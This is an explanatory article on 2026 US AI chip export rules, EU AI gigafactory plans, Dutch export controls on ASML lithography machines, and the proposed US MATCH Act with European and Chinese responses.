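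The US nearly issued its promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule in early 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), Commerce officials had drafted a rule requiring US approval for virtually all AI chip exports, to any country. German and French buyers could have needed permission as well as Polish ones.

Under the draft rule described in Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to Washington. For 200,000 or more, the Commerce Department was considering requiring security guarantees or foreign investment in American data centres. The department withdrew the planned rule on 13 March without a public explanation, and an official said it had only ever been a draft.

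So the Diffusion Rule remained law, unenforced, for another eight months. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026. The new rule has no country caps, but it adds licence requirements for five countries outside the EU where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

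The rule mainly targets remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions through data centres in third countries. The background was a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

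A supplier now needs a US licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. The limit covers all such customers combined, and an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

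The rule also covers European operators. Suppose a company in Frankfurt buys 5,000 H100s for German customers and later rents 1,000 of them to the European branch of a Chinese carmaker. Morrison Foerster notes that a change of use after the original export can bring the chips under the new control. Putting them into a European-made server doesn't avoid the control, because the de minimis exemption for small shares of American content does not apply.

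This suits the diversion problem better than a cap on Poland or Portugal, because it depends on who uses the chips. But it is harder to enforce, since an operator has to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, and a Chinese company may rent through an intermediary.

The EU still faces the risk of new limits. The November rule kept the part of the Diffusion Rule that extends US jurisdiction over advanced chips worldwide, including those made in Taiwan. The US could therefore bring back licence requirements for Europe by changing the list of countries. The November rule took effect the day it was published, and the public had 60 days to comment afterwards, so European buyers might get little warning of new limits.

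### Gigafactories on American chips

The EU is meanwhile planning to buy chips on a larger scale, and they will still be American. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, at a total cost of about €30 billion. The call is supposed to raise over €10 billion from the EU and national governments and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened.

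Split evenly across the seven gigafactories, €30 billion is about €4.3 billion per site. With 100,000 chips at each site, that is €43,000 per chip, which also has to cover the building, cooling, networks and power supply. Some sites may well end up with fewer chips. The $40 billion in the joint statement is probably more than the cost of all seven gigafactories, so private data centres would also have to make large purchases to reach it.

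The Commission wants the gigafactories to make Europe's AI infrastructure "sovereign". They would give European companies and researchers computing power inside the EU, under EU law and often under European management, which is an improvement on renting it from an American cloud company. Once the chips are installed, the US would also find it harder to take that capacity away with a new export rule. But the sites would still need American chips for every expansion and replacement.

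Andrei Stan (2026) reports in *7 „gigafabrici" de AI de ultimă generație* that the gigafactories are due to open by mid-2028. The Commission's proposed AI-chip plant would come too late to supply their first chips, and perhaps too late to supply the first replacements.

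## Dutch export controls on ASML and the US MATCH Act

The United States can restrict exports of AI chips because American companies design them. It has less control over the machines that print the chips, because ASML builds those in the Netherlands and the Dutch government decides on the export licences. Since 2018 Washington has pressed the Dutch to keep the most advanced machines out of China, and they have largely complied. Under the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, the US would impose its own limits if the Dutch ones were looser.

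### How the Dutch controls grew

The first dispute was over an EUV machine that the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship to a Chinese customer in 2018. EUV machines were already on the EU's common list, so the government could stop the sale without a new law. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had lobbied against the sale. The Dutch government did not renew the licence when it expired in mid-2019, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

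Exports of immersion DUV machines were harder to block because the common list did not yet cover them. In October 2022 the US restricted what its own toolmakers could sell to advanced Chinese fabs, then asked the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. In March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that new controls would prevent unwanted military use of Dutch goods, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership.

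The resulting rule, a national control list under Article 9 of the EU dual-use regulation, took effect on 1 September 2023. It covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better (ASML's NXT:2000i and later models) and some deposition equipment. It required a licence for exports to any destination outside the EU, not just China. ASML could still ship some machines under licences for 2023, but the government partly revoked one of these around the end of the year.

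The United States went further in October 2023, claiming authority over exports of two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese fabs. It set the de minimis threshold for these machines at zero but exempted any that the exporting country itself controlled. The Dutch government adopted the American control on 7 September 2024 by adding both models to its national list. This returned the licensing decision to the Netherlands, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington.

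In December 2024 the US extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and several other allies. Six weeks later the Dutch government took its last step, announcing controls on certain measuring and inspection tools, which fabs use to find defects and check that the layers of a chip line up. These controls, again under Article 9, took effect on 1 April 2025.

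In November 2025, the EU moved part of this national regime to the European level by adding the NXT:2000i and its successors to its common list. The NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i remain under the Dutch rule because their overlay is coarser than 1.50 nm.

### ASML's sales in China

ASML's business in China grew while these controls tightened:

| Year | China's share |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% of machine sales |
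| 2023 | 29% of machine sales |
| 2024 | 41% of machine sales |
| 2025 | 33% of machine sales |
| 2026 (company forecast) | About 20% of total revenue |

Chinese chipmakers were buying ahead of further restrictions, and ASML had machines to sell them because customers elsewhere had postponed orders. Many of these machines went to fabs for mainstream chips, which the controls did not target. China's share of ASML's sales is expected to fall in 2026, partly because demand for AI chips is rising outside China, which reduces the share even if Chinese orders hold steady.

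The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion. If revenue rises somewhat in 2026 and China accounts for a fifth of it, sales there would be $8 to 9 billion, so the estimate amounts to losing nearly all of them. It is probably an upper limit, because the bill does not cover some Chinese customers.

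### What the MATCH Act would ban

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 13 April 2026. It contains one ban that depends on the machine and another that depends on the customer.

The first ban would keep certain machines out of all of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Exporters would need a licence, and the policy would be to refuse every application. The bill names all immersion DUV machines and some etching and deposition equipment. US officials would add other tools if these countries' own versions are not as good as the market leader's or cover less than 75 percent of their demand. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, would be exempt.

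The second ban covers nearly everything a chip plant might buy from abroad, but only for three groups of customers: Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips, Chinese makers of chip equipment, and every plant belonging to Huawei, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It applies to any product containing a chip presumed to be made with American software or equipment, which today means almost any machine. ASML therefore could not sell SMIC even an old non-immersion DUV machine for a plant that makes washing machine chips.

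Both bans cover servicing, including for machines that Chinese fabs already own. The Senate text defines servicing broadly enough to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and advice by phone. A lithography machine needs regular maintenance and spare parts to stay accurate. Without ASML's help, a Chinese fab could probably keep one running for a while, but it would spoil more chips and lose more production time.

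### The 150 days

The bill gives allied governments a chance to adopt the same limits themselves. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the US Commerce and State departments would list the machines and plants it covers. By day 150, they would have to certify to Congress that each allied country that makes such equipment had matched the American controls or that diplomacy with it had failed. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was taking concrete steps to comply.

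If an ally still had not matched the controls, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to that ally's companies. It could claim authority over the finished machine or restrict the use of an essential American component. The second method would be especially effective against ASML, because ASML makes the light sources for its DUV machines at Cymer, a subsidiary in San Diego.

Suppose Hua Hong orders an NXT:1980i to make 40 nm chips for cars. Dutch officials currently consider the export application and may approve it. If the Netherlands matched the US controls, they would have to refuse it, and if it did not, the US would block the sale itself. Matching the controls would therefore leave the formal decision with the Dutch but require them to reach the same result as the US. If they later relaxed their policy, the US would have to reinstate its own controls.

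A House version would give allies more time. Representative Baumgartner offered it in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Applications to sell | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
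| Servicing at the targeted plants | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

A presumption of denial leaves officials some room to approve an exceptional case.

### Into the defence bill

The sponsors' best chance of passing the MATCH Act is to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A measure attached to that bill doesn't need its own floor vote in either chamber, and the president can reject it only by vetoing the whole bill.

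An early revision of the MATCH Act narrowed the limits on one kind of etching equipment and softened those on servicing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. It kept the five named companies, the 150-day deadline and the ban on immersion DUV machines. Tom's Hardware considers the transfer of power from the executive to Congress the bill's most important feature. The Commerce Department can already impose many of these controls, but it can also hold them back as part of a deal with Beijing or The Hague, which a law would make much harder.

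In July the bill was due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks' office. The defence bill was stalled because Democrats, objecting to its cost and the war with Iran, had voted against opening debate on it.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip export measures for the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that they included the MATCH Act and that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures.

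Congress had not released the final text by 4 December. Faisal describes a compromise that keeps the 150 days but lets ASML service restricted machines in China with US permission. How much this helps ASML depends on how readily Washington would grant permission, and the compromise would change little if officials denied requests by default.

### The American case

The sponsors mainly argue that American toolmakers already face limits that their foreign competitors do not. Since October 2022, US rules have stopped American companies and citizens from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, and US toolmakers withdrew engineers from some plants within days. Dutch and Japanese engineers could often keep working there. American companies lose business while the Chinese fabs keep running, so the US gets only part of the intended benefit.

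The sponsors also argue that controls on named companies are easy to evade. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Ricketts describes the current system as a patchwork that China evades through front companies. Once an immersion machine is inside China, a foreign official has little chance of checking which plant uses it. A countrywide ban avoids this problem because the seller doesn't need to identify the real customer.

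That is a good argument for controlling machines by country. The claim about unequal treatment needs qualifying, because American firms still sell a great deal in China. A US House committee on competition with China found in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading toolmakers in 2024, about 39 percent of those firms' combined sales. Three of the five are American. The rules do differ, especially on servicing, but American and foreign toolmakers were both profiting from the business that remained legal.

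### Is there "no leakage"?

The Dutch government objects mainly to the US deciding what ASML may export. It formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) that the government also called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. The Netherlands has tightened its controls three times since 2023, so it can fairly say that negotiation works. It would also bear much of the harm from a stricter policy, through lost sales and any Chinese reprisals.

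Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that Europe's existing controls were effective, with "no leakage".

No public evidence shows that ASML has shipped controlled machines without a licence, so he may well be right if that is what leakage means. But China has made advanced chips with equipment it bought legally. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, which the research firm TechInsights confirmed by taking the phone apart. In December 2025 TechInsights found that a newer SMIC process had come close to 5 nm, though it still trailed TSMC and Samsung. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it relied on immersion DUV machines, which only ASML and Japan's Nikon sell in quantity.

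The controls came too late to prevent this. Chinese fabs had bought immersion machines for years before September 2023, and could still get older models afterwards. Reuters also reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine using parts from older ASML machines, obtained through second-hand markets. A national licensing system has little control over used parts that have already left Europe.

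Even so, the controls have had an effect. In June 2025 the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei's output is limited partly because making such chips without EUV takes extra work and creates more waste. The remaining gap in the controls therefore has more to do with older machines and their maintenance, which the MATCH Act targets, than with illegal exports.

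### Would a ban help Chinese toolmakers?

ASML has repeatedly criticised the MATCH Act, arguing that cutting China off would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). A new toolmaker needs customers willing to put up with unreliable early machines and help improve them. A fab has little reason to take that risk while it can buy from ASML. Under a ban, ASML would also lose income that it spends on research.

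Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that the Chinese government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Chinese firms have made the most progress in etching and cleaning, where their products are good enough for many fabs. American restrictions gave those fabs a strong reason to try them.

China was trying to replace foreign equipment long before the export controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and has funded lithography research since before then. The effort continued even as Chinese companies bought record amounts from ASML in 2023 and 2024, while a team in Shenzhen was working on an EUV prototype. According to Reuters, the prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips, and the government was aiming for 2028.

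A ban would probably speed up Chinese toolmaking somewhat but still reduce Chinese chip production for several years, because China is furthest behind in lithography. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends largely on how long China needs to build good immersion machines in volume. Ten years would give the US a long period of restricted Chinese supply, but if China needs only three, ASML would lose a large market in exchange for a short delay.

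The bill is meant to deal with this by targeting tools that China can't replace. But it names immersion DUV outright, and its coverage of other tools depends on what China can make on the day the bill becomes law. A machine could therefore stay banned after Chinese companies had learned to make it, and the ban would then cost European firms sales without keeping anything from China.

### Europe's response

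EU trade ministers discussed the bill in Brussels on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays POLITICO's reporting. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own reasons to object, since its companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers. Zeiss warned that the bill would burden European firms disproportionately and could disrupt supply chains.

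The Commission was also preparing for the bill to pass, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026), whose opening names no measures. EU law offers two obvious options. The anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, allows the EU to impose tariffs and other restrictions on a country that uses trade pressure to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. The older blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign laws.

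The EU's anti-coercion instrument and blocking statute would both be difficult to use. A finding of coercion requires a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The six countries that spoke up on 30 November have about 45 percent. The blocking statute could make it impossible for ASML to comply with both European and American law. Since ASML depends on its San Diego plant and on American customers and suppliers, American penalties would probably hurt it more than European ones.

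China could retaliate as well, particularly if the Netherlands matched the American controls under its own law. China already requires licences for exports of gallium and germanium. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in the magnets of precision machinery, but then suspended many of these controls in a truce with Washington. During the Nexperia dispute, a Chinese export ban on cheap parts quickly affected European car factories. If Washington imposed the controls on ASML instead, the Dutch could tell Beijing that they had opposed them, but this might not prevent retaliation.

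The Netherlands has moved closer to the US on supply chains. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the materials, energy and chips that AI needs. The Dutch had attended the launch but had not signed its declaration, which is not legally binding. Also in June, the Dutch government was lobbying in Washington against the MATCH Act. Membership in Pax Silica would not exempt ASML from the Act, because the Senate bill's treatment of allies depends only on the controls they have in place.

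The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).
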